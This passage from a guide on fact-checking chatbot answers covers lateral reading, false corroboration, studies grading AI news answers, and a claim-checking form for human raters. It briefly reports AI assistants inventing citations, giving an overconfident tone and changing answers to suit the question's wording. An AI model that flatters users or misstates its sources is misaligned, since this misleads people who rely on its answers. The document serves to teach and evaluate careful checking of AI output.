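| Stop | Asks whether they know the source before reading; later, checks that they haven't drifted from their purpose | Before step 1, and step 5 |
| Investigate the source | Finds out the publisher's expertise and agenda | Step 3 |
| Find better coverage | Looks for a more trusted or thorough account of the same claim | Step 4 |
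| Trace to the original context | Finds where a claim, quotation or image came from and compares the two versions | Steps 1 and 2, and step 4 if the cited page isn't the origin |

The order is different because SIFT begins with a page the reader has come across, and Caulfield wants people to know what they are reading before they read it. A rater begins with a chatbot's sentence and a link that may not support it. Searching the page for a number takes a few seconds, and if the number isn't there, researching the publisher would waste time. The rater should still identify the publisher before reading the page closely or believing it.

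Caulfield has since proposed a similar change. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he keeps source checking but moves it later. The user first enters the claim into an AI search tool, then asks for the evidence for and against it. He tried this on a social media post about a company buying up bowling alleys and driving out the leagues. The second answer included a claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling could bring in about $60,000, more than a league brings in over a whole season. Many of its citations led to the discussion site Reddit, and Caulfield says he would trace the figure before using it for anything beyond idle curiosity.

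He reports that neutral follow-up questions improved the answers in more than a thousand tests. But he graded those tests with an automated tool he had built, and he did the work while helping Google with a curriculum about its own product. Even if he is right, the improved answer is still AI text, so a rater has to check its claims the same way as those in the first answer. The rater can still use it to learn what the disagreement is about and what to search for.

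### When the text has no author

SIFT already covers cases in which the source hardly matters. Caulfield imagines an article from a "Save the Koalas Foundation" announcing that koalas are extinct. A reader who wants to know whether this is true may do better to ignore the foundation and look for the best coverage of the subject. The source nearly always matters this little with AI answers, since they have no author. The rater therefore applies lateral reading to the pages the answer cites or, if it cites none, to the claim itself.

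Laflen (2026), in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, had each student in a technical writing class ask ChatGPT to define a term about electronic waste, find three to five other definitions online and compare them. Most of ChatGPT's definitions were accurate. "End of use" refers to when an owner no longer wants a device, but one student found that ChatGPT's definition of it fitted "end of life" better. She hadn't known either term beforehand and noticed the problem only when she read the other definitions. The Digital Inquiry Group's lesson *AI Chatbot Claims* applies lateral reading in much the same way.

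The students also looked up which version of ChatGPT they had used and when its training data ended. This is the nearest equivalent to looking up an author. It can warn a reader that an answer may be out of date, but it can't show whether a particular definition is right.

Tracing a claim from an AI answer often takes more than one click. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes a class exercise on whether a study showed that eating chocolate improves memory. Google's AI tool linked to a news site's page about the study, which linked to the journal article. The article's summary points mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. Someone who stopped at the news page could have missed this. Caulfield says AI tools very often link to a page about a study instead of the study itself.

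### What polish and references say about accuracy

Most of the historians who looked at the American College of Pediatricians' website took its references as a sign of quality. References in AI answers can mislead people in the same way. Laflen asked Google's Gemini to write a paper, with real sources, arguing for the abolition of stairs. It produced a well-organised text that cited three documents from well-known organisations. Two of them didn't exist as cited. The third, a World Health Organization report on disability, was real but didn't argue for abolishing stairs. Apart from some incomplete reference details, nothing in the text indicated a problem, so a vertical reader would have had little chance of noticing one.

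Real links aren't a reliable sign of a good answer. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and received an AI Overview for 96% of them. They used an automated checker to compare the statements with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the checker's mistakes, they estimated that the pages supported 57% of the cited statements (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). This is much lower than the 89% that Xu and colleagues found, probably in part because the health questions were harder. The two teams also used different automated checkers.

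Agnoli and colleagues then had another AI model grade the answers against criteria written by doctors. Answers with better-supported statements were no more accurate (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The 320 answers without citations earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and the others earned 39%.

The researchers compared whole answers, not individual statements, and omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the answers lost, while errors accounted for only 11%. The result therefore does not show that an unsupported statement is as likely to be true as a supported one. For a rater, it is mainly a warning against giving an answer a good accuracy score because it has many links, or because the links support it.

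### Two errors and the steps that catch them

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists examine AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) describes many of the errors the journalists found. Two of these errors show why no single step is enough to check an answer.

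When asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT wrote that it had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. A reader would take this to mean about 11%. But according to the cited source, only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to assess, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. ChatGPT's sentence was inaccurate because it omitted the number of events assessed. Neither percentage describes all 219 events, because the other 190 lacked enough data.

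A rater who searched the page for "219" and "25" would have found both numbers and might have approved the claim. The rater could catch the error only by reading the sentences around the numbers and checking what the 25 is a share of. Investigating the publisher would not have helped, because the source was right. A second article might not have helped either if the rater checked only that it also contained 25.

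In the other case, Microsoft's Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a 2023 article from CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. But Sweden had joined in 2024, and NATO had 32 members when Copilot answered.

Here the answer passes both checks, because the cited page supports the claim and its publisher is reputable. Even a second source might repeat the outdated number, since another newspaper could have reached it independently in 2023. To catch the error, the rater has to notice the page's date or find a more original source, such as NATO's current list of members.

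| Step | The 25 of 219 weather events | NATO's 30 members |
|---|---|---|
| Find the numbers on the cited page | Misses it | Misses it, unless the rater notes the date |
| Compare the whole passage with the claim | Catches it | Misses it |
| Learn who publishes the page | Misses it | Misses it |
| Find another article with the same number | Misses it | Misses it if that article is also old |
| Find the original or current record | Catches it if the rater looks for the total | Catches it |

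A rater can reduce the risk of both errors by writing down, before opening the link, what is being counted and as of what date. Asking "25 of which events?" or "30 members on what date?" is more useful than asking whether the number appears on the page.

### False corroboration

Several sources may agree with a claim only because they all got it from the same place. This is false corroboration, and it is perhaps the easiest way to go wrong at step 4, because the rater has looked for more evidence and seems to have found it.

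Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that sources of a certain kind back 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If one of them backs the claim, the chance that it is true rises to 80%, which is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2). If another backs it independently, the chance rises to 94%, or 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04). If the other source simply copied the first, the chance stays at 80%, no matter how many more copies there are.

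News reports often share an origin. Yezza and colleagues describe an answer from Perplexity, an AI search engine, that credited information about an earthquake in Myanmar to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. The RTBF articles came almost entirely from news agencies. Many outlets print the same agency's reports, so a rater who found the same death toll in a newspaper might have been reading the same report twice.

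Sources can also share an interest. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two pages from the Kremlin and one from a Russian embassy. All three came from one government, so they weren't independent accounts. They may be adequate for the dates of his terms, but the journalist who reviewed the answer noted that it left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in power.

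AI-written pages make the problem worse, because a chatbot may cite a page that another chatbot wrote. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity described a Google search update that never happened and cited two AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. In the BBC and EBU study, Gemini supported a statement about Greenland with a link to a conversation with Gemini. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports a Guardian finding that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, cited Elon Musk's AI-generated encyclopedia, Grokipedia, nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions.

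One invented page can start this process. Lily Ray, who writes about search engines, published an article about a Google update she had made up, which she said Google approved between slices of leftover pizza. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews were repeating the story, including the pizza, although her site was its only source (PPC Land, *The AI slop loop*). She deleted the article, but other sites had already picked it up. A rater who searched afterwards could have found several pages that agreed with one another without finding the original.

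Ray's test used a subject on which no honest page contradicted her, so it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary questions. The problem is more likely with new or obscure subjects. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray describes finding AI-generated articles about the "winners and losers" of a real Google update while Google was still rolling it out and reliable reporting was not yet available.

AI tools may also agree with each other more often as AI-generated pages spread. Axios, in *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026), reports simulations in which AI search tools that relied on such pages increasingly made the same recommendations. The research comes from Graphite, a company that sells advice on appearing in AI search results, and simulations can't show how much this has happened on the real web.

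Raters will probably encounter false corroboration most often in the AI summary above a page of search results. Such a summary appeared for nearly all of Agnoli and colleagues' health questions. A rater who searches Google for a claim and finds a summary that supports it has found another AI text, which may draw on the same pages as the answer under review. If that answer came from Gemini, Google's AI wrote both. The links in the summary can still be useful. In Xu and colleagues' data, about 30% of the websites cited in a summary did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. A rater can open the links and judge them like any others, without counting the summary as a source.

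### How to test whether sources are independent

The most useful test is to ask how the writer of each page could know. A reporter may have attended the meeting, an official may have taken the water samples, or a researcher may have analysed the data. If the writer relied on someone else, the rater follows the link or named source back as far as possible. For example, if a newspaper, a tourist site and a swimming blog all give the 92% figure for Lake Orrin, and all three lead back to one council press release, they count as one source. A page that gives no source, and whose writer had no obvious way of knowing, adds no support for the claim.

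When a page doesn't show where its claim came from, other signs may reveal that it was copied. The rater can search for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks to see whether the same sentence appears elsewhere. A shared mistake is even better evidence, as with the British newspapers that all described the same harmless grenade as live. The name of a news agency at the top or bottom of an article often reveals a common origin. Dates help too, since a page can't have copied something that appeared after it. Two sites with the same owner or funder may have the same reason to mislead, even if each wrote its own text.

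These tests work whether or not the rater can tell that AI wrote a page. Ray recognised the articles she found by their filler text, AI-generated images and failure to name any winner or loser. A better-written page would have none of these faults, but if it gave no source that the rater could follow, the rater could still expose it by asking how the author could know.

How independent a source needs to be depends on the claim. The council's table is enough to confirm what the council's samples showed, since a second source could only repeat it. But the council may have sampled on good days or in the wrong places, so to check whether the lake was clean, the rater would want results from someone who took their own samples.

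### When people chose to verify an answer

All this assumes that people check the answers that need checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this assumption in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. For each participant, three of the answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a web search or use any other site or AI tool, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

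Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened at least one web page other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, while 63 opened none for any question. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on this choice. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants were somewhat more likely to open other pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this impression was a poor guide because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

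Opening more of these pages was not associated with choosing the right answer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people saw the chatbot's answer first and were satisfied with a single page that agreed. This is plausible, but the extension recorded only which pages people opened, not what they read there. Many participants also said they had looked for agreement between several sources.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the result. The researchers picked subjects on which web pages conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the wrong answer. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many pages credit Asian elephants, which passed the test in a better-known study from 2006. Anyone searching for support for "elephants" would easily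 have found it. Counting pages could not have settled the question, but tracing the claim to the two studies and comparing their dates would have. Web pages conflict less on ordinary questions, so web searches probably help more in everyday use than they did here.

People who consulted other AI tools more often did get more answers right, and the researchers propose this as an alternative way to verify. The evidence for that is weak, because the same person did no better on questions for which they used more AI sources than usual. People who consult several AI tools may just be better at such tasks. A rater can reasonably use another chatbot to find pages, but this experiment gives no good reason to treat that chatbot's agreement as corroboration.

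Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly. About half saw a version that used emojis and enthusiastic language, while others saw a neutral one. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's friendliness when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it.

Paid raters may behave differently, since checking is part of their job, and people willing to install a tracking extension may not be typical. But if raters resemble these participants, telling them to verify whatever seems doubtful will lead some to check every answer and others to check none, largely regardless of which answers are wrong.

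## What happened when journalists and fact-checkers rated AI answers

Three projects in 2025 and 2026 graded chatbots' answers to questions about news and public affairs. One used broadcasters' journalists, another used professional fact-checkers, and the third used AI software tuned to match experts' judgements. All three found many faults, but they differed considerably in what they counted as a fault.

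### How 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers

The examples about extreme weather and NATO's membership came from a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, which BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes in full. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, translated where necessary. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, so the results apply to chatbots that are now about a year and a half old.

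The organisers took the questions from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". They chose subjects that most of the broadcasters had covered, and did not try to trick the assistants. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories, but the main figures don't include these.

The 271 journalists who rated the answers did not see which assistant had written each one, but this blinding was probably imperfect. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited sources in a way that was wrong or impossible to verify, often with a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources". No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers, so a journalist who had read a few of Gemini's could have recognised the pattern.

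The journalists rated each aspect of an answer as "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor mistakes that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant mistakes that could. A significant accuracy issue is close to a *material error*, this field's term for an error large enough to mislead the reader about something that matters to the question.

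Journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it, so an answer was not wrong just because later news made it outdated. An answer from late May 2025 that called Francis the current pope was wrong, because he had died in April.

Before they started, the journalists received written and video instructions, with examples for every question of the difference between "some issues" and "significant issues". Afterwards, a team at each broadcaster reviewed every significant issue to check that the journalist had given clear evidence and classified it correctly. The reviewers compared similar cases and, if necessary, went back to the journalist. The central team then also reviewed the data.

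This resembles the second reading that a published fact-check gets, except that the procedure did not include rechecking answers a journalist had passed. The reviewers could remove an unfair finding of serious error, but any errors the journalist missed probably went undetected.

### What the journalists found

Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had a significant issue of at least one kind, and 81% had an issue of some sort. The journalists judged five things:

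| What they judged | Answers with significant issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing: whether the sources support the claims | 31% | Under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico's new name, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one about a mumps outbreak |
| Accuracy, including direct quotations | 20% | ChatGPT named Francis as pope a month after his death |
| Context: whether a non-expert could understand the answer | 14% | Copilot called the spread of bird flu worrying without explaining whether people could catch it |
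| Separating opinion from fact | 6% | Copilot gave the White House's account of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it |
| Editorialising: adding value judgements to a broadcaster's reporting | 6% | ChatGPT credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with calling Trump's methods "simplistic", a word RTBF had not used |

The last percentage covers only the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content. A companion toolkit from the BBC and EBU breaks these problems into narrower categories, such as invented links and false claims that a broadcaster has no content on a subject. It adds problems with how the AI responds, including an overconfident tone and answers that change to suit the wording of the question.

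Sourcing was the most common problem largely because of Gemini. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, partly because 42% had no link to a specific page, which counted as a significant issue. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant sourcing issues would have been 18%.

The broadcasters' own prompt may have made this worse. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the BBC/EBU report suggests that Gemini complied only by crediting the broadcaster, without linking to it. People who ask the same question without that instruction might see less of this problem.

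The 20% figure for accuracy combines two questions. The first asked how factually accurate the answer was. For that question, the appendix lists significant issues in 464 of 2,709 answers (17%): 135 from ChatGPT, 124 from Copilot, 94 from Gemini and 111 from Perplexity.

The other question was whether direct quotations matched their source. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 128 (12%) had significant issues with them. The headline figure counts answers that failed on either question, so it must include roughly 80 with a serious misquotation but no other serious inaccuracy. In one answer, Perplexity changed a British union leader's words from "savage pay cuts", as quoted in the cited BBC article, to "drastic pay reductions".

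Gemini did best on the general accuracy question, with significant issues in 14% of its answers, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. Gemini also had by far the worst sourcing, yet it apparently made the fewest serious factual errors. The journalists may have missed more of its errors because they had fewer links to follow. If they didn't, ranking the assistants by sourcing would have given the wrong order for accuracy.

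Results varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had the most trouble with changing figures, complicated sequences of events and questions that mix fact with opinion. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions well in advance, so the study probably included fewer breaking stories than a typical day's news.

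There was some evidence that AI answers improved over time. In an earlier BBC study, which used answers from December 2024, 51% of 362 answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% of 237 in the BBC's part of the 2025 study. This drop is too large to be explained by chance in which answers the journalists saw, but the questions were different, and easier ones may account for part of it. The fall in significant accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance.

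### Hours per answer, and an unknown level of agreement

The journalists' feedback suggests that checking one answer could take several hours, partly because poor sourcing made the evidence hard to find. The Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that ChatGPT cited two sources for an answer about China's exports, but many of the numbers in the answer appeared in neither source. The journalist found those numbers nearly impossible to verify.

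The BBC/EBU report gives no average time, so this may describe only the worst cases. But it is plausible, given how long magazine checkers take to check even a short article.

The methodology appendix gives no measure of how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. Each answer seems to have had only one original evaluator, so there may have been nothing to calculate it from. This matters because the broadcasters' results varied so much:

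| | All broadcasters | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |

Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, but chance alone would usually keep the first figure within about nine points of 45%. The assistants may really have done worse in some languages. For example, they were more likely to leave out links when the question was not in English. Or some newsrooms may have been stricter than others about what would mislead a reader. The BBC/EBU report accepts that differences in how people used the scale probably explain some of the variation, but nobody can tell how much.

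The German broadcasters ARD and ZDF could fairly easily have checked whether their journalists were equally strict by exchanging a few dozen answers and rating them again. The overall 45% may still be about right if strict and lenient ratings roughly balanced out. Comparisons between countries are much less reliable, and the report itself warns against them.

The broadcasters also had an interest in the result. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada was among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names protects against favouring one company, but not against a general wish to find fault with AI. The published examples reduce this worry because readers can compare many of them with the cited pages.

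### Full Fact's benchmark of repeated answers

The broadcasters collected one answer per question from each assistant in each language. Full Fact's fact-checkers and data scientists instead asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks, then annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple factual queries, and others concerned disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact published its first benchmark report on this work, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026.

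Full Fact wrote its own benchmark answer to each question and scored the chatbots on five criteria:

- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot names good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when it may not be.
- Consistency: whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
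- Civic responsibility: whether information on democratically important questions is balanced and avoids amplifying misinformation.

The main addition to what the broadcasters measured is consistency, or how much a chatbot's answers to the same question vary from day to day. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in five. A rater who sees only one answer has an 80% chance of seeing a correct one and missing the problem. Someone checking the answers every day for ten weeks would almost certainly notice it.

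The chatbots gave reliable and accurate answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave out-of-date information as if it were still correct, or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a single answer to questions on which England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. They were inconsistent in naming their sources. In a handful of cases their answers to the same question changed materially, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

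A rater could easily miss the error about the four nations. A rule can be correct for England, and a government website may support it word for word, but it can be the wrong advice for a reader in Scotland. To catch this, the rater has to check where the rule applies as well as whether it exists. A benchmark answer that lists the differences between the nations makes the error much easier to see.

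Benchmark answers probably also save time, because the fact-checker can research a question once and compare dozens of answers with the result. Someone still has to check separately any claims that the benchmark answer doesn't cover, and update the benchmark answers whenever a rule or figure changes.

The benchmark can help identify the kinds of mistake chatbots keep making, but it can't show how often they are wrong in general because it has only 22 questions, all chosen with British readers in mind.

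### A separate trial with claims already in circulation

Full Fact has also published results from a test that is separate from the benchmark. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims before and after publishing fact-checks of them. In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. For example, most of the models said that an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real.

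The published account does not give the total number of answers, so the 39 errors can't be converted to an error rate. Full Fact chose subjects on which false material was already spreading, and many questions were about images or video, which are harder to check than text. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI also objected to the channel and said the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

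These are reasonable objections to treating the trial as a measure of what ordinary users see. Full Fact replied in part that it can't tell which models people are using in apps or online. The dispute shows how much the model version and how it is accessed can affect results, even when testers and companies use the same claims.

When asked again after Full Fact published its article, some chatbots corrected themselves, often citing that article. The chatbots that cited it did not independently confirm Full Fact's findings, because they had taken their answers from it. Grok withdrew a quotation that it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but its new answer falsely said that he was not the mayor of New York. A rater who checked only whether the original error was gone would have approved the new answer.

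### NewsBench and its AI judges

A third exercise covered far more answers by using AI to judge them. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, reports on 12,542 answers that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok gave to 3,136 prompts. The subjects ranged from elections and foreign affairs to health care and consumer questions. The AI judges assessed each answer's factual accuracy, neutrality and choice of sources.

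The experts did not read all 12,542 of the answers that Forum AI calls "expert-judged". They were former cabinet officials and leaders of Congress, economists, journalists and people with national security experience, from both main American parties. AIChief lists the historian Niall Ferguson, the journalist Fareed Zakaria, the former secretary of state Antony Blinken and the former House speaker Kevin McCarthy among Forum AI's geopolitics experts.

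Forum AI explains the procedure in *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*. Its staff first asked experts how they would analyze an answer to a difficult political question, and turned their explanations into criteria. The experts then applied the criteria to real answers, while the staff looked for disagreements among them and rewrote the criteria. Finally, the company tuned AI judges on the experts' verdicts and reasoning. It sends the hardest cases back to people.

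For NewsBench, Forum AI continued until the AI judges agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance. If the judges and the experts each marked 30% of answers as wrong, they would agree on 58% by chance alone, and 86% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.67, which is respectable but leaves a fair amount of disagreement.

The AI judges found at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of the answers. The announcement gives only one figure, 86%, for the judges' agreement with the experts on all three aspects. If that figure applies to accuracy, the judges differed from the experts on 14% of answers. The experts would then have found errors in somewhere between about 16% of answers, if every difference was a false alarm, and about 44%, if every difference was a missed error. The 30% figure is right if the two kinds of mistake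 were equally common.

ChatGPT had errors in about 9% of its answers, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. The small gap between Claude and Grok probably means little, but the large gap between those two and ChatGPT is harder to explain as mistakes in judging the answers. As in the broadcasters' study, better sourcing did not mean greater accuracy. Claude had the best average score for source quality, while ChatGPT had the lowest error rate even though 51% of its answers on foreign policy cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet.

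90% of answers about elections failed, meaning that they contained a factual error, leaned towards one side or used a poor source. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on neutrality or sources. Those faults can matter, but a reader who sees "90% flawed" may well think that nine in ten answers contained false statements.

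Forum AI has a commercial interest in these results. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that Brown, a former television anchor and head of news at Meta, had raised $3 million for the company, which evaluates AI models. Poor chatbot scores make outside evaluators seem more necessary. The figures may still be right, and the announcement includes examples that anyone can check, such as Gemini's claim that certain health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by at least 65% when the approved average was about 22%.

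The same interest applies to Forum AI's opinion of ordinary raters. In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, the company argues that the typical rater lacks the background to judge, for instance, whether an answer about Iran's nuclear programme treats competing arguments fairly. That may be true of such questions, but the company argues the point without comparing its experts with trained generalists. It also says that experts' advantage is their judgement rather than knowing more facts, so even if it is right, generalists might do well enough at checking whether a premium rose by 22% or 65%.

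### Why the error rates cannot be compared

It is tempting to set the broadcasters' 17% beside NewsBench's 30% and conclude that chatbots became less accurate between 2025 and 2026. But the two figures measure different things:

| | BBC/EBU | Full Fact's benchmark | NewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 common news questions in 14 languages | 22 questions for British readers, repeated daily | 3,136 prompts on American and world affairs |
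| Who judged | Journalists, with review of significant issues | Fact-checkers and data scientists, using benchmark answers | AI judges tuned to experts |
| What counted as a factual error | An inaccuracy that could materially mislead the reader | An inaccurate claim or a misrepresentation of the evidence | Any verifiable error, such as a wrong date or number |
| Result for accuracy | 17% significant, or 20% with quotations | Mixed, described in words | About 30% |

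The threshold for counting an answer as inaccurate can account for the difference by itself. In the broadcasters' data, also counting the 840 answers that had "some issues" with accuracy raises the share with an inaccuracy from 17% to 48%. NewsBench's errors included stock prices off by a few dollars and market dates off by one day. The broadcasters' journalists might have called some of these minor, depending on what the user had asked.

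The two studies used different questions, languages, models and judges, so the drop from 48% to 30% doesn't show that chatbots improved either. ChatGPT had the highest rate of significant inaccuracies on the broadcasters' accuracy question but the lowest error rate on NewsBench. A better model may explain this, since OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default by October 2025, but the other differences between the studies may also explain it.

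All these rates also count answers, not claims, which penalises long answers. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with 15 claims has a 37% chance. A chatbot could improve its score by making fewer claims. In the broadcasters' study, Copilot's short answers had the lowest rate of serious misquotations (4% of answers with quotations) but the highest rate of serious problems with context (23% of all answers). Niwa and colleagues' figure of 21% is a share of claims, so it can't be compared directly with these rates.

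Chatbots can do much better on tests that look only for particular falsehoods. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports on questions that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact similarly found that no chatbot repeated the central misinformation when asked its sensitive questions. Rejecting a well-known falsehood is a narrower task than getting every date, figure and quotation right, so a chatbot that does it well can still get details wrong.

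## Building the practices into a rater workflow

The journalists and fact-checkers who graded chatbots' answers already had professional habits, and some spent hours on a single answer. A company with thousands of raters has to use its instructions, its rating form and the way it pays to get careful checking from people with less experience and less time. Google and its researchers have published two rater manuals that each cover part of the job.

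### Google's manual for search raters

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) is the manual for contractors who judge search results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 182-page edition of 11 September 2025 was still current in October 2026. About 16,000 people did this work in 2023, and Google expects raters to take a test on the manual before they start. Google pools their scores to compare versions of its search engine, so no single score changes a page's ranking.

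In tasks where raters score the quality of a web page, they must research the website's reputation, using a method close to lateral reading. Google tells them to be sceptical of what websites claim about themselves and to look for news articles, Wikipedia entries and experts' recommendations. It also teaches them search commands such as "ibm -site:ibm.com", which finds pages about IBM that are not on IBM's own website. Historian K, whose search for minimumwage.com returned the organisation's own pages, could have used this kind of command.

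The manual also covers a case that Wineburg and McGrew did not report on, the honest but obscure website. Google tells raters that finding no information about a small site is neither a good nor a bad sign, and that they should then pay more attention to the page itself, particularly on subjects such as health and money. This is a return to vertical reading, which is reasonable when raters have no other evidence.

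The manual has these gaps mostly because it was written for judging whole pages rather than individual statements. The rater gives each page one overall score, from Lowest to Highest. That score reflects effort, originality and skill as well as accuracy, so a developer can't tell from a "Medium" whether the page contains a wrong figure or is merely unoriginal. The manual has no section on splitting a text into claims or recording the passage that confirms each one.

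Raters also have to assume that boxes of live information, such as weather forecasts and share prices, are up to date, because they may see the boxes hours or days late. That is sensible for the weather, but raters applying a similar rule to AI answers would have missed Copilot's outdated figure for NATO's membership. This matters in practice because, as Rijo notes, the latest edition added examples for rating Google's AI Overviews.

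### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) includes a manual for comparing AI text with a source. Under the manual, a text is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would accept it after the words "according to the source".

Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and a chatbot replies, "He was 25 years old." In this context, the reply means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that dates his birth to February 1943 and the album to November 1968 supports the reply, even if it doesn't mention his age.

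The rater first sees the conversation without the source and decides whether the reply is understandable. If it is, the source appears, and the rater decides whether it supports everything in the reply. The researchers found it crucial to hide the source at the start, since raters may otherwise use it to fill gaps in a vague reply. They did not test this in a controlled comparison, but their finding suggests that the order of the steps can affect the verdict.

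The standard for support is strict. In one training example, a chatbot replies that the New York subway opened in late 1904, and the reply fails because the source gives only the year.

Rashkin and colleagues told raters to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that to a separate task. A false reply can therefore pass their test if its source supports it. The researchers supplied the source, so raters never had to search for anything. Each text got a single yes or no, so the unsupported word "late" counted as much as a wrong century would have, and a reply can fail even if it would mislead nobody.

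A company could combine Google's research into publishers with this test of support. It would still need a step for confirming a claim with an independent source, which neither manual includes, and a way to record how much an error matters.

### A form for checking claims

Here is how a rater might fill in a form for four claims from the chatbot's answer about swimming in Lake Orrin:

| Claim | Support from the cited page | Quality of the cited page | Truth | Seriousness of error | Evidence |
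|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In summer 2023, 92% of the council's samples from the north beach met the standard | Partial: names no beach | Weak: the owner rents out cottages by the lake | True | None | Link to the council's table: "46 of 50" |
| Lifeguards are on duty every day until 6 p.m. | Full | Good: the town's website, but last year's page | False: weekends only this year | Dangerous | Link to this year's timetable: "Saturdays and Sundays" |
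| Closing the sewage outlet caused the fall in bacteria | No citation | None to judge | Could not verify | Unknown | Searched council reports and local news; found no study of the cause |
| Swimming is free | No citation | None to judge | Not checked | Unknown | None |

The first two rows show why support, source quality and truth need separate columns. The claim about water samples is true, but the cited page is weak and supports only part of it. The claim about lifeguards is false, even though a good source fully supports it. The developer can see that the chatbot needed a better source for the first claim and a newer source for the second, which a single accuracy score would not show. Filling in the extra columns takes the rater only a few clicks per claim.

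The software can keep the overall score locked until raters have filled in these columns for the chosen claims, so that they look at sources before they judge. Otherwise a rater can settle on a score from the answer's tone and look for reasons afterwards. A trained rater might need a minute to find the passage and another minute and a half to learn who publishes the page. The company can reduce this time by saving raters' notes on publishers for others to use. Each note needs a date and links, since a mistake in it would mislead every rater who relied on it.

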